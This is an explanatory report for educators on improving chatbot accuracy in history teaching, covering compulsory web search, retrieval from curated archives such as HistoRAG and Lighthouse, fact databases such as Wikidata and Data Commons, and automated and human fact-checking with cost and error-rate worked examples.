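The result is 1,287 days. The program handles leap years and the lengths of the months, where a model working from memory might slip.

Code can still return a wrong answer if the model enters dates from different calendars. Suppose a student asks how many days passed between the Bolshevik seizure of power and the armistice of 11 November 1918. If the model enters 25 October 1917, the date in the calendar Russia used at the time, the program returns 382 days. The correct answer is 369, counted from 7 November, the date in the modern calendar.

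Python's standard date tool doesn't accept years before 1 CE, so a model working with earlier dates has to write the rules for them into its program. For example, Augustus was born in September 63 BCE and died in August 14 CE. Adding 63 and 14 gives 77, but the program has to subtract one year because there was no year zero and another because he died a month before his birthday, which makes him 75 at his death.

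A wrong fact can also go unnoticed when the calculation is correct. If search returns the wrong birth year for one boxer, the total will be wrong even though the program adds correctly. A useful answer therefore lists the dates it used, with a source for each, so that a student can check them separately from the sum.

### When to require search

Search adds little for facts that a leading model reliably gets right without it. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) asked several systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. One GPT system never searched and got them all right. The only error came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia.

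It makes sense to require search for questions about quotations, references, obscure details and recent events, which always need a source, and for any statement that students will copy into their own work with a citation.

Developers can usually make a chatbot search every time, rather than only giving it the option, and Kale's results suggest that this is worth doing for simple current facts. Kale built a program that always sent the question to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. On the 288 questions about recent changes, GPT-5 got 90.9% right with this program and 71.4% with its own search. The search engines also differed, so compulsory searching may not explain the whole gain. The program used only titles and snippets, which was enough because Kale had chosen questions that a simple search could answer.

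A teacher using an ordinary chatbot can use the standing instructions to require it to search before answering, open the page, link to it, and say so if no page contains the answer. Walters and colleagues didn't test an instruction to open pages, but they found that repeating the whole question after each opened page fixed 41 of 157 failed checks, so reminders can help a little.

The teacher then needs to check that the model followed the instructions. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) requires each system to list the addresses of all the pages it visited, and checks whether the information in its answer could have come from those pages. A teacher can do the same by hand for a few answers. If the facts in an answer aren't on the pages, the model probably supplied them from memory.

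Searching is cheap for a single question. Kale paid $10 per 1,000 searches, or about one cent per question. Haiku 4.5 gave 261 more right answers for $7.38 in search fees, a little under three cents each. If 500 students asked 20 questions a week for 36 weeks, with one search per question, the fees would be about $3,600. This doesn't include the charge for the extra text the model reads, which grows when it opens long pages. A school that pays a fixed subscription may not see these charges, but its tool may limit how often students can search.

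Harder questions cost more because they need more searches. The models in the FACTS search test averaged three to five searches per question, which would cost three to five cents at the same price. Harder questions also take longer, since the model has to wait for each search and read the results. HistAgent needed about 20 minutes per question, which might suit a research project but not a lesson.

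## Answering from a chosen collection of sources

A chatbot that searches the open web relies on whatever pages the search engine returns. A school can instead give it a collection that a teacher or archivist has chosen, such as a textbook or the records of a local society, and tell it to answer only from those sources. This is also retrieval-augmented generation, but someone has to prepare the collection first.

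In *HistoRAG*, Duan and Guo (2026) describe a system for teachers preparing lessons on one region's twentieth-century history. Its sources are 36 scanned volumes of biographies, organizational histories, name rosters and similar books, nearly 14,000 pages in all. It also draws on official catalogs with about 20,000 records of heritage sites, museum objects and historical events. The system is meant to cite a volume and page, or the name of a catalog, for every fact in an answer.

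### Turning pages into clean text

A teacher with a digital textbook already has the text, but software has to extract it from scanned pages. Conventional character-recognition programs tend to leave obvious gibberish where they fail. Newer vision language models, which can take a whole page image as input, produce much smoother text but may replace an unreadable word with a plausible one.

HistoRAG uses a vision language model, but the University of South Carolina team behind Lighthouse, the chatbot for civil rights archives, decided against one. *Lighthouse* reports that in pilot tests on handwritten documents, such models were broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, places and organizations. A wrong name can create a false fact, and the team preferred losing information to inventing it. They therefore kept transcripts that a conventional program had made in 2018, even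 though it had extracted only two words from one printed page. They then deleted empty, duplicate and unreadable transcripts and corrected common misreadings.

Duan and Guo try to limit the risk by recording a confidence score for each line. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the line's pieces of text. If a line has four pieces with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.50, its score is about 0.83. These scores are the model's own estimates, and Duan and Guo still plan to check them against human transcriptions. A vision model seems a reasonable choice for printed books, but someone should check the names in handwritten text.

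HistoRAG also tidies the text by removing page numbers, tables of contents and repeated page headers, and by rejoining paragraphs split across pages. If a header such as "The Revolution of 1848" stayed on 30 pages, all 30 would match a question about that revolution, even those about something else.

### Splitting the text into passages

The software then cuts the text into passages, because it can give the model only a small part of a large collection at a time. Short passages are precise, but one may include "he resigned in May" without the person's name. Longer passages keep that context but also include more irrelevant text.

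HistoRAG groups whole paragraphs into passages of about 500 characters and splits longer paragraphs at the ends of sentences. The books appear to be in Chinese, in which 500 characters hold about as much as 300 English words. This produces 20,554 passages, each stored with its page numbers so that answers can cite them. Duan and Guo don't compare passage lengths, so a school would have to try two or three on its own questions.

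### Searching by keyword or by meaning

The standard method of keyword search, BM25, scores every passage by the words it shares with the question. Each shared word adds:

IDF × *f*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*/*A*))

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the length of the passage and *A* is the average length. The settings *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF measures how rare the word is. If *n* of the collection's *N* passages contain it, a common version is:

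IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5))

In a collection of 20,554 passages, a surname found in 20 passages has an IDF of 6.9 and a word found in 5,000 has an IDF of 1.4, so the surname counts about five times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, and a hundred occurrences multiply it by no more than 2.2.

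Keyword search takes little computing power, needs no language model and finds exact names well. It fails when the question and the source use different words. In *Lighthouse*'s example, someone asks how people in South Carolina fought "to have a voice in elections", but the documents may refer to voting rights instead.

Searching by meaning can handle such a question. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest lists. This method can confuse two villages or two regiments, because passages about them can have almost the same embeddings.

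HistoRAG searches by keyword and by meaning, then merges the results. A passage scores 1/(60 + its rank) in each search, so one that comes third in both gets 2/63, or 0.0317. A passage that comes first by keyword and tenth by meaning gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, and ranks just below the first.

The system then multiplies each total by 0.5 + 0.5*c*⁴, where *c* is the passage's transcription confidence. If *c* is 0.9 for the first passage and 1 for the second, the first passage's score drops to 0.0263 and the second ranks above it. Even a very badly transcribed passage loses at most half its score, so it can still appear when nothing else matches.

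### Writing the answer, or declining to

The program numbers the retrieved passages and sends them to the model with the question. HistoRAG instructs the model to put a citation mark after every factual statement and to give separate accounts where sources disagree. The program, rather than the model, then lists each source's volume and page from stored records, which largely prevents invented references. The model can still misread a passage or cite the wrong one.

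The designer also has to decide what the tool does when no passage fits the question. A strict tool replies that the collection doesn't contain the answer. A permissive one answers from the model's memory instead, which produces more answers but leaves students unsure where each came from. The strict design is better for a tool advertised as answering from a particular textbook.

HistoRAG instructs the model to state when the evidence is insufficient. Duan and Guo didn't include unanswerable questions in their test, so it doesn't show how often the model follows this instruction. A school can check by asking about a neighboring town that the collection doesn't cover.

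### How much each part of HistoRAG helped

Duan and Guo used 166 questions to adjust the system's settings and another 350 to test it. They compared it with three simpler kinds of retrieval and with the same language model answering without retrieval. A second model graded the answers against a key, and counts had to match exactly.

| Right answers | Counts and lists | Single facts | Dates and times | Several documents | All |
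|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 4.7% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Search by meaning | 14.1% | 72.4% | 93.5% | 19.1% | 46.3% |
| Keyword search | 54.7% | 91.7% | 87.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| Both searches merged | 30.2% | 87.6% | 90.3% | 27.9% | 58.9% |
| HistoRAG | 92.5% | 86.9% | 96.8% | 48.5% | 82.0% |

The model could hardly have learned this material in training, since the details come from scanned regional books and catalogs, so its 8.6% is a very low starting point. Giving a chatbot a textbook chapter on the French Revolution would improve its answers much less, because it can already give most of the chapter's facts without the text.

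Keyword search did much better than search by meaning, and merging the two did worse than keywords alone. The merging formula gives both searches equal weight, so the weaker one can push good passages down the list. But the test probably favors keywords, because a model wrote the single-fact questions from the passages and likely reused their wording. Students who haven't read the books will use other words, so a school should compare the methods on questions students have typed.

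#### Counting needs a database

Suppose a teacher asks how many protected sites there are in one county. Retrieval returns a handful of passages, but the answer depends on every record for that county. HistoRAG therefore puts the catalogs into a database, and the model writes a query in the database language SQL. In simplified form it might be:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sites WHERE county = 'Northfield'`

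The database does the counting. To help the model write the query, the program gives it the names of the columns and some of the values in them. If the query fails, the program gives the model the error message and one more try.

The database raised accuracy on counts and lists from 54.7% with keyword search to 92.5%. The answer key also came from SQL queries, so it shares any errors in the records. If the same temple appears in two catalogs under different names, both the key and the chatbot may count it twice, and the answer will still be marked right.

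Counting questions account for most of HistoRAG's lead. On the other 244 questions, the scores work out to 77.5% for HistoRAG and 73.8% for keyword search, a difference of nine questions. Keyword search did slightly better on questions about single facts. A school that wants a chatbot to answer from a textbook could reasonably start with keyword search and add a database only if students will ask for counts or lists.

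#### Why joining documents is hard

Other questions need facts from two books. One book might say that a certain doctor led a medical unit, and another might give the year the doctor died. If a student asks when the leader of the medical unit died, a search finds the first passage but is likely to miss the second, because the question doesn't include the doctor's name.

HistoRAG tries to solve this with a knowledge graph, a network of people, places, organizations and events joined by relations such as "led" or "died at". The program looks up the names in a question and follows their links, including links between volumes. Without the graph, accuracy on these questions was 26.5%.

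Misread names can split one person into two in the graph. HistoRAG merges two similar names only if the rarer one always occurs in lines with a confidence below 0.9 and the other is at least five times as common. It never merges people with different surnames, or names of only two characters, where a single character is half the name.

Even so, HistoRAG got more than half of the questions about several documents wrong. It depends on the model picking out the right names and the graph containing the link, and it follows links only one step. To save money, Duan and Guo built the graph from the 40% of passages with the most names and dates. Using 20% gave 44.1% accuracy at about half the cost, so using more than 40% might help a little. They also wrote the multi-document questions from pairs of passages that share a name in the graph, which may make them easier for HistoRAG than real questions.

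Normally the model first decides whether a question needs the text, the database, the graph or some combination of them. When the program instead consulted all three for every question, accuracy on these questions fell by 16.1 points because irrelevant records crowded out useful passages. LightRAG, another graph-based system, used about 30 times as much text per question as HistoRAG and got 70.9% of the 244 questions right, slightly fewer than keyword search.

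### Answers that experts wrote in advance

Lighthouse shows two other ways to use an archive. So far it covers one collection, the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and political organizer. One version is a small language model fine-tuned (given extra training) on the papers. It can't cite the document behind an answer because the material is stored in the model itself. Another version matches the question to a list and returns a stored answer with its sources. A hybrid uses a language model to answer, but switches to the stored answers if the topic is sensitive or the model's confidence seems low.

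For questions of interpretation, three graduate students wrote answers independently, a historian combined them, and another expert rated the result. One question was whether McCray needed to organize the Progressive Democratic Party, which aimed to increase Black participation in politics. One student answered "Yes" and another "Not necessary, but effective." The expert gave the short combined answer 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness. A longer version, which explained that the state's Democratic Party shut Black people out of its primaries, got 5 and 4.

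Stored answers are as reliable as the people who write them, but they cover only the questions someone expected. They could suit a museum that hears the same 50 questions every week, but they are less useful for a class that chooses its own research topics.

*Lighthouse* tested the versions on 50 factual questions and 10 questions of interpretation. The stored-answer version scored highest on the factual questions, followed by the hybrid, but this was almost certain because the developers had set up the stored-answer version with the test's own questions. The scores also measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, not whether the answer is right, so a chatbot that gives the right year in a full sentence scores lower than one that gives only the year.

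Fine-tuning improved the scores on factual questions, but a chat model without this extra training did better on interpretation, apparently because its longer answers looked more like the experts'. These results don't provide an error rate that a school could use.

The advice to instructors is more helpful. *Lighthouse* suggests using the chatbot to introduce students to archives whose own search functions are hard to use, alongside lessons on historians' writing and on judging sources. The paper argues that it would be wrong to make the chatbot the only or even the main interpreter of the documents. A teacher who follows this advice needs a version that links to its sources, so the fine-tuned model alone is not enough.

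### When the collection doesn't hold the answer

HistoRAG's test questions came from its own collection, so the collection always contained the answers. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from a source that often didn't contain them. Its test, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions from 125 works, including Qing dynasty documents and specialist studies, and drew up detailed marking criteria. The retrieval experiment, however, used Chinese Wikipedia rather than those works.

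Retrieval helped a little. The 17 models with usable results in every setting averaged 20.7 out of 100 with retrieval, compared with 17.8 with a plain prompt. But they scored higher, averaging 23.3, when they were given no documents and told to analyze who, what, when, where, why and how. The retrieval averages appear to rest on only 72 questions and the others on as many as 360, so part of that gap may be chance.

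Retrieval scored slightly higher than any of the prompts on questions of fact, but on historical reasoning it averaged about 18, compared with about 26 for a prompt telling the model to act as a historian. Supplying more passages did not consistently raise scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 27.4 with ten passages to 25.5 with a hundred.

Gao and colleagues blame the lack of good material on ancient history in the available collections, and they found that the retrieved fragments often distracted the models. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with the 125 works. The best support for it is that historians who took the test scored 29.3 from memory and 60.7 when they could consult reference works. The right sources can therefore make a large difference, at least to someone who knows how to use them.

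Before building anything, a teacher can collect 20 questions from students and look for the answers in the proposed collection by hand. If half the answers are missing, better search software won't find them.

### Fact databases

Some questions call for a much larger database than a school could build. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, describes more than 120 million items in about 20 billion statements, according to *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026). A statement links an item to a value through a property, such as Jane Austen, date of birth, 16 December 1775. To look up that date, a chatbot has to write a query in a language called SPARQL:

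`SELECT ?date WHERE { wd:Q36322 wdt:P569 ?date }`

In Wikidata, Q36322 is the code for Jane Austen and P569 is the code for date of birth. If the model gets Austen's code wrong, the query may still run and return someone else's date of birth. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* explains that models often write valid queries without understanding how Wikidata organizes its facts.

Wikimedia therefore offers tools that let the model search for the item and look at its properties before running the query. Saadé (2025), who manages the project, presents this as a way to reduce invented codes. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland announced a free index for searching Wikidata by meaning, so a model can find an item even when the question uses different words for it (*Toward Reliable Generative AIs*, 2025).

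A competition in 2026 showed how hard it still is to turn questions into database queries. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report the results of eight entries, including their own, which won, in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*. One task had 50 questions in English and Spanish about DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and the other had 50 in English and German about a company's private data.

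The winning system finds similar questions that already have a correct query and shows them to GPT-5.2 with a description of the database. Its calls to the model cost less than $3 in total. Systems were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of returned results that are correct with the share of all correct results that are returned. The winner scored 0.72 in English and 0.78 in Spanish on DBpedia, and 0.85 in English and 0.81 in German on the company's data. On the English DBpedia questions, the runner-up scored 0.61 and five other systems scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

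A query can have a good F1 score and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a student asks how many battles a general fought, and the query finds eight of the ten and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.89, but the count is wrong. A useful tool would list the battles so that the student might notice that some are missing.

#### Official statistics

Google's Data Commons brings together figures from the United Nations, census offices and other public bodies. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a set of models called DataGemma to use it, and tested them in *Knowing When to Ask*. The model writes a question in ordinary English, such as "How many auto thefts in Palo Alto". A program then picks out the place and the statistic, finds the code for each, puts the codes into one of a few query templates, and fetches the number.

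Researchers tested two designs on 101 questions. In one, the model answers with its own number and the program puts the official figure from Data Commons beside it as a check. The official figure was right about 58% of the time, while the model's own number was right 5% or 17% of the time, depending on the model. When Data Commons didn't have the exact statistic, it often returned a related one, which a student could easily mistake for the right one.

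In the other design, the program fetches whole tables before Gemini 1.5 Pro writes its answer. With the tables, about 99% of the figures in its answers were accurate, compared with 39% of the 28 figures it gave without them. But the graders checked the figures against the fetched tables, so a number copied correctly from the wrong table would have passed.

The model was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. Between 72% and 76% of its conclusions were right, depending on which model had written the database questions. One unsupported conclusion was that a median age of 35 indicated many young professionals and families.

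Official figures appeared in answers to only 24% to 29% of the test questions, mainly because Data Commons lacked the data or the model's query was poor. Data Commons had more than 180,000 statistics for the United States as a whole, but far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world, so a class in Kenya would have found many more gaps than one in the United States.

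Those models are now old. In September 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a service that lets chatbots connect directly to Data Commons. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) introduced a hosted version, so schools no longer have to install the service themselves. Before fetching any statistics, a model can look up which ones exist, where they come from and how far back they go.

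According to Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, the service can list Canada's population since 1964 but doesn't cover events. A history class could use it to study population growth or trade, but not to find out who signed a treaty. The page warns users to double-check the answers and gives no accuracy figures.

The International Monetary Fund built its StatGPT tool on the same principle. The model writes a query to an official database, which supplies the number. The IMF team reports in *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) that ordinary chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In one test, described in Conversable Economist's *statgpt the dangers of asking ai about statistics* (2026), the team entered the same request for the growth rates of seven leading economies ten times.

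### A closed collection or the open web

The open web covers far more than any school's collection, but not everything. The chatbots that invented entries for Setsuko's diary had no copy of it. Once someone adds the translation to a closed collection, a chatbot can quote the real entry about Saipan. Questions outside the collection will go unanswered, which is correct if the chatbot tells the user it has no source.

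Schools and universities also have to decide where to keep private or copyrighted texts. When the University of Arizona surveyed its staff and students, their main concern about commercial chatbots was losing control of their data. *AI-VERDE* (Mithun, Noriega-Atala and colleagues, 2025) describes the university's response, a service that runs on its own computers and has a separate collection for each course. In its first six months, 78 people used it. A single school might struggle to run something similar, so it should at least check what a provider is allowed to do with the files.

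A closed collection goes out of date unless someone updates it. A chatbot that answers from a 2019 textbook will give NATO's membership as 29, an older figure than the one Copilot took from a 2023 news story. Storing the publication date with every passage lets the model add "as of 2019" to its answer. Outdated sources are less of a problem for medieval history than for current politics, although historians revise their views of the Middle Ages too.

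Choosing the sources also means choosing the point of view. McCray's papers show South Carolina's civil rights movement largely as one of its organizers saw it. If a collection contains only Italian textbooks, a chatbot using it may credit Marconi with inventing the radio without mentioning Popov. HistoRAG's rule of reporting disagreements can't help when the collection contains only one side, and the page references will look as convincing as those from a balanced collection.

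The web is also selective. *Lighthouse* explains that the familiar story of the civil rights movement runs from 1954 to 1965, centers on Martin Luther King Jr., and tends to leave out the South Carolina court cases of the 1940s and local leaders such as Modjeska Simkins and Septima Clark. A chatbot that relies on popular web pages will probably repeat that story, while an archive can correct it. A school can also publish a list of what its collection contains and ask a second teacher what is missing, which nobody can do for the whole web.

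For most classes, it makes sense for the tool to search the collection first and the web only when the collection has nothing relevant. The tool should label the two kinds of answer differently, so that students can see when an answer comes from outside the sources their teacher chose.

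## Checking an answer before a student sees it

A chatbot can misread a passage even when a teacher chose the source. A checking step looks for errors in a draft answer before the student sees it, but it misses some false statements and rejects some true ones.

### From draft to checked answer

Most checkers work on one claim at a time. Suppose a draft reads "Jane Austen published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813. It carried her name on the title page." The checker then

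1. splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "it" with the book's title and "her" with Austen's name
2. searches for evidence about each claim
3. judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it
4. corrects, removes or flags any claim that fails

The date passes the check, but the claim about the title page fails because the first edition described the author only as the writer of *Sense and Sensibility*.

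Correcting a claim gives the student the most useful answer, but it may add a new error. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that rewriting can also change the substance of a draft while making it look better supported. Removing a claim may leave an explanation incomplete, and flagging one only helps students who pay attention to the flag.

Some mistakes begin when a checker splits an answer into claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one checker twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers also read 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

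A checker can also be less accurate on the claim the student most needs than it is on average. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people label 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about Japanese social media rumors. A quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were mostly supporting detail. All six models they tested as checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the direct answers, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

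### Checking without sources

The simplest way to check an answer is to have the model that wrote it do the checking. In an early method called Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them, and uses those answers to revise. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers each question separately, without seeing the draft, so that the draft's wording can't influence the answers. Without outside evidence, though, the model is checking the draft against the same memory it used to write it.

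*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can check its own answers. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. It labelled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Discarding the answers it rejected would have lowered the error rate only from 24.5% to about 18%. When the model got a second attempt at every question, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

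The model was better at spotting errors in answers it hadn't written, even plausible ones. This is one reason to hide the draft, and Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, give another. They gave four models passages containing the answers to questions that the models had got wrong from memory. In some conversations, they also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. This cut the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano by 16.1 percentage points, while the other three models lost between 0 and 2 points. Hiding the draft takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it for every model.

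Another method, SelfCheckGPT, has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. It would probably have caught the three different titles a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but it can't catch an error the model makes every time. In the Polish exam study, six models got the question about the two chronicle extracts wrong on all three attempts.

A second model can also do the checking. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained one to find an error, mark the words that contain it and suggest a correction, without looking anything up. On their own test, it was right 89.1% of the time about whether a text contained an error. But many of those errors contradicted a text that came with the question, so a model could find them by comparing the answer with that text. The checker often missed plain factual errors, including ones that confused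 periods, people or events, mainly because it lacked background knowledge. A history teacher would care most about these errors. A second model may also share the first one's mistakes, as models often do.

Niwa and colleagues found that models check claims more accurately when they are given evidence. They tested six models on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 without evidence, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the passage that settled the claim.

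### Checking against the web

The best-known search-based checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced in 2024. An earlier method, FActScore, split biographies into small facts and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE extended this approach to other topics and searches the web. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the snippets that come back and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

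SAFE checks claims against search snippets without opening the pages, so it can reject true claims and accept false ones. If the number of men a town lost in a war appears only in a table halfway down a page, the snippet will probably leave it out, and SAFE may reject a correct figure. A snippet reading "the mayor resigned in 1848" may seem to confirm a claim about one town when the page is about another.

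Fan and colleagues built a checker that can open web pages and PDF files. It stops searching once it has enough evidence and reads the most relevant parts of what it found, up to about 1,500 words. They compared it with SAFE and with an OpenAI model that had web search. Two postgraduate students judged the same claims, which came from ten answers to research questions.

| Agreement on | Whether the reference is right | Whether the source supports the claim |
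|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the people's joint verdict | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with the joint verdict | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker with the joint verdict | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three checkers did well at checking references but less well at judging whether the source supported the claim, which requires reading the source. The sample had only about 120 claims, so the gap between SAFE and the new checker is about seven claims, and some of it may be due to chance.

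A larger test found a much wider gap. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from long AI-written research reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly, while accepting every claim would have scored about 60%. It accepted only 41% of the supported claims, and about a quarter of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

The researchers' own checker reads the whole report for context, retrieves and summarizes documents, and then searches each document for details that show whether the claim is true. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Research reports are harder to check than most schoolwork because the evidence for a claim is often spread across a paper.

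#### Why a rejected claim may be true

VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results. Amatya and colleagues audited it on claims from a small model's answers. Among the claims on which both human judges agreed, 97% of those VeriScore accepted were supported, but so were 35% of those it rejected. VeriScore labels a true claim the same as a false one if its searches find no support.

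Users can mostly trust such a checker when it accepts a simple claim, but they should recheck the claims it rejects. On the research reports in *DeepFact*, VeriScore was right about only 72% of the claims it accepted, so with harder material users should recheck both accepted and rejected claims.

The choice of evidence also changes the verdicts. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same claims from biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share that passed fell by about 20 percentage points. A single article covers less than the web. A checker that uses only a class textbook will likewise reject many true statements. That is appropriate if the tool is presented as answering from the textbook and the student sees "not in the textbook" rather than "false".

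### Joining self-checking with retrieval

Recent systems use the draft answer to guide a new search. In *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a model drafts a short answer from search snippets. The program then adds the draft to the question and searches again, which can bring up evidence against the draft. The model then keeps or revises the draft, and must quote evidence for any revision. Simple rules block revisions that don't fit the question, such as an answer to "what year" that contains no date or number.

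In one example, the model was asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and its draft answer was Collin Roesler. A search using that name returned a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the model corrected its answer.

On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the extra checking step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 67.7% correct and GPT-5 from 67.3% to 73.1%. It changed only 5.6% of Claude's answers, improving 180 and making 8 worse. The starting scores were well below what GPT-5 reaches with its own web search, probably because the drafts relied on snippets rather than full pages. A chatbot that reads full pages may therefore gain less from checking.

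Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined Chain-of-Verification with retrieval for longer answers about engineering. The system scores its confidence in each claim, retrieves more documents when the score is low, and flags whatever it still can't verify. It scored 71.4 for factual accuracy, compared with 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for self-checking alone. The models were small or old and the documents weren't historical, so the ranking of the three methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

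A checker can find only evidence that its sources contain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that plan their own searches, warns that a system required to cite something for every claim may attach an irrelevant source. A checker should therefore be able to report that it found no evidence.

### What a human reviewer adds

People check claims slowly, and less accurately than one might expect. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports in their own fields. The set included 143 hidden test claims with known verdicts, most containing a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

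The specialists did much better when they reviewed a checker's verdict and evidence. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds, each with a stronger checker. In one round, the checker alone was right about 73% of the time, and the specialists using it were right about 80% of the time. When the checker was wrong and a specialist had been right, the specialist kept the right answer in about 19 of 23 cases. Seeing the same claims in every round might have helped the specialists. But in the round with 80% accuracy, none of them corrected a mistake when the checker was wrong too, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the checker's evidence.

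This suggests that teachers should use a checker to gather evidence and make the final decision themselves. The checker should therefore show the passage it relied on as well as a verdict.

Reviewers may disagree most in the humanities. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) asked people to judge claims from several academic fields. In arts and humanities they agreed on 73% of claims, but their kappa was only 0.06, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers attributed this to subjectivity about what counts as a fact in these fields. A reviewer would do better to flag a claim such as "the treaty humiliated Germany" as an interpretation than to pass or fail it.

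Careful human checking is also expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. The chatbot answers in their study averaged 11.3 claims, so a full check of an average answer cost about $85.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 80 of the wrong claims and also flags 45 correct ones.

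| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Removing all 125 flagged claims lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.3%, leaving 20 wrong claims among 875. But it also removes 45 true claims, which make up 36% of those flagged.

A person could review the flagged claims instead. In Fan and colleagues' study, checking a claim against academic papers took about five minutes. At that speed, reviewing the 125 flagged claims would take about ten hours, while reviewing all 1,000 claims would take about 83. If the reviewer keeps the 45 correct claims and fixes the 80 wrong ones, the answers lose no content and 2% of the claims are still wrong.

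The remaining errors may still affect many students. If the 1,000 claims came from 100 answers of ten claims each, up to 20 answers would contain an error. A student might also trust those answers more if the tool labels them "checked".

False alarms become a bigger problem as chatbots improve. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and the checker still catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones. It catches 8 errors and raises about 50 false alarms, so about 86% of its flags are mistaken. A reviewer who finds that most flags are false may stop reading them carefully. On easy topics, where a leading model rarely errs, a checker may remove more good material than bad unless someone reviews its flags.

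The teacher can easily estimate both rates for a real tool by running the checker on answers that someone has already graded, then counting the errors it catches and the correct claims it flags.

### Checked quiz questions

Quizzes suit this kind of checking because each question has a fixed structure. Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, describe a system that writes multiple-choice science and mathematics questions in the style of the American Advanced Placement exams. One program, based on the small model GPT-4.1-nano, writes the question, four choices, the answer and an explanation. Other programs look for four faults:

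- an explanation that doesn't match the answer
- a question that doesn't have exactly one right answer
- a factual error
- a mistake in calculation or logic

If the checkers find a fault, they send feedback and the writer tries again. The rate of faults fell by about 50% after one round of revision and by more than 90% after seven.

Wang and Katsaggelos don't give the number of questions, and the only graders they describe are the system's own fault-finding programs, which also guided the revisions. A system that rewrites a question until it passes a check will score well on that check, whether or not the question is right. Wang also works for Stellar Learning Technologies, which has an AI learning app. The method is sensible, but the 90% figure is weak evidence that the questions are correct, and "hallucination-free" is an overstatement.

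A subject teacher could get better evidence by grading a random mix of questions from before and after the revisions, without knowing which were which. A version for history would also need sources, because a program can't work out who signed a treaty the way it can redo a calculation.

### Worksheets and live chat

Teachers prepare quizzes and worksheets before students use them, so there is time for a thorough check. A teacher can run a slow checker overnight, read its evidence and fix the mistakes, which benefits every student who uses the material. At five minutes per claim, checking 20 quiz answers by hand takes 100 minutes, so a short quiz doesn't need an automatic filter to reduce the work.

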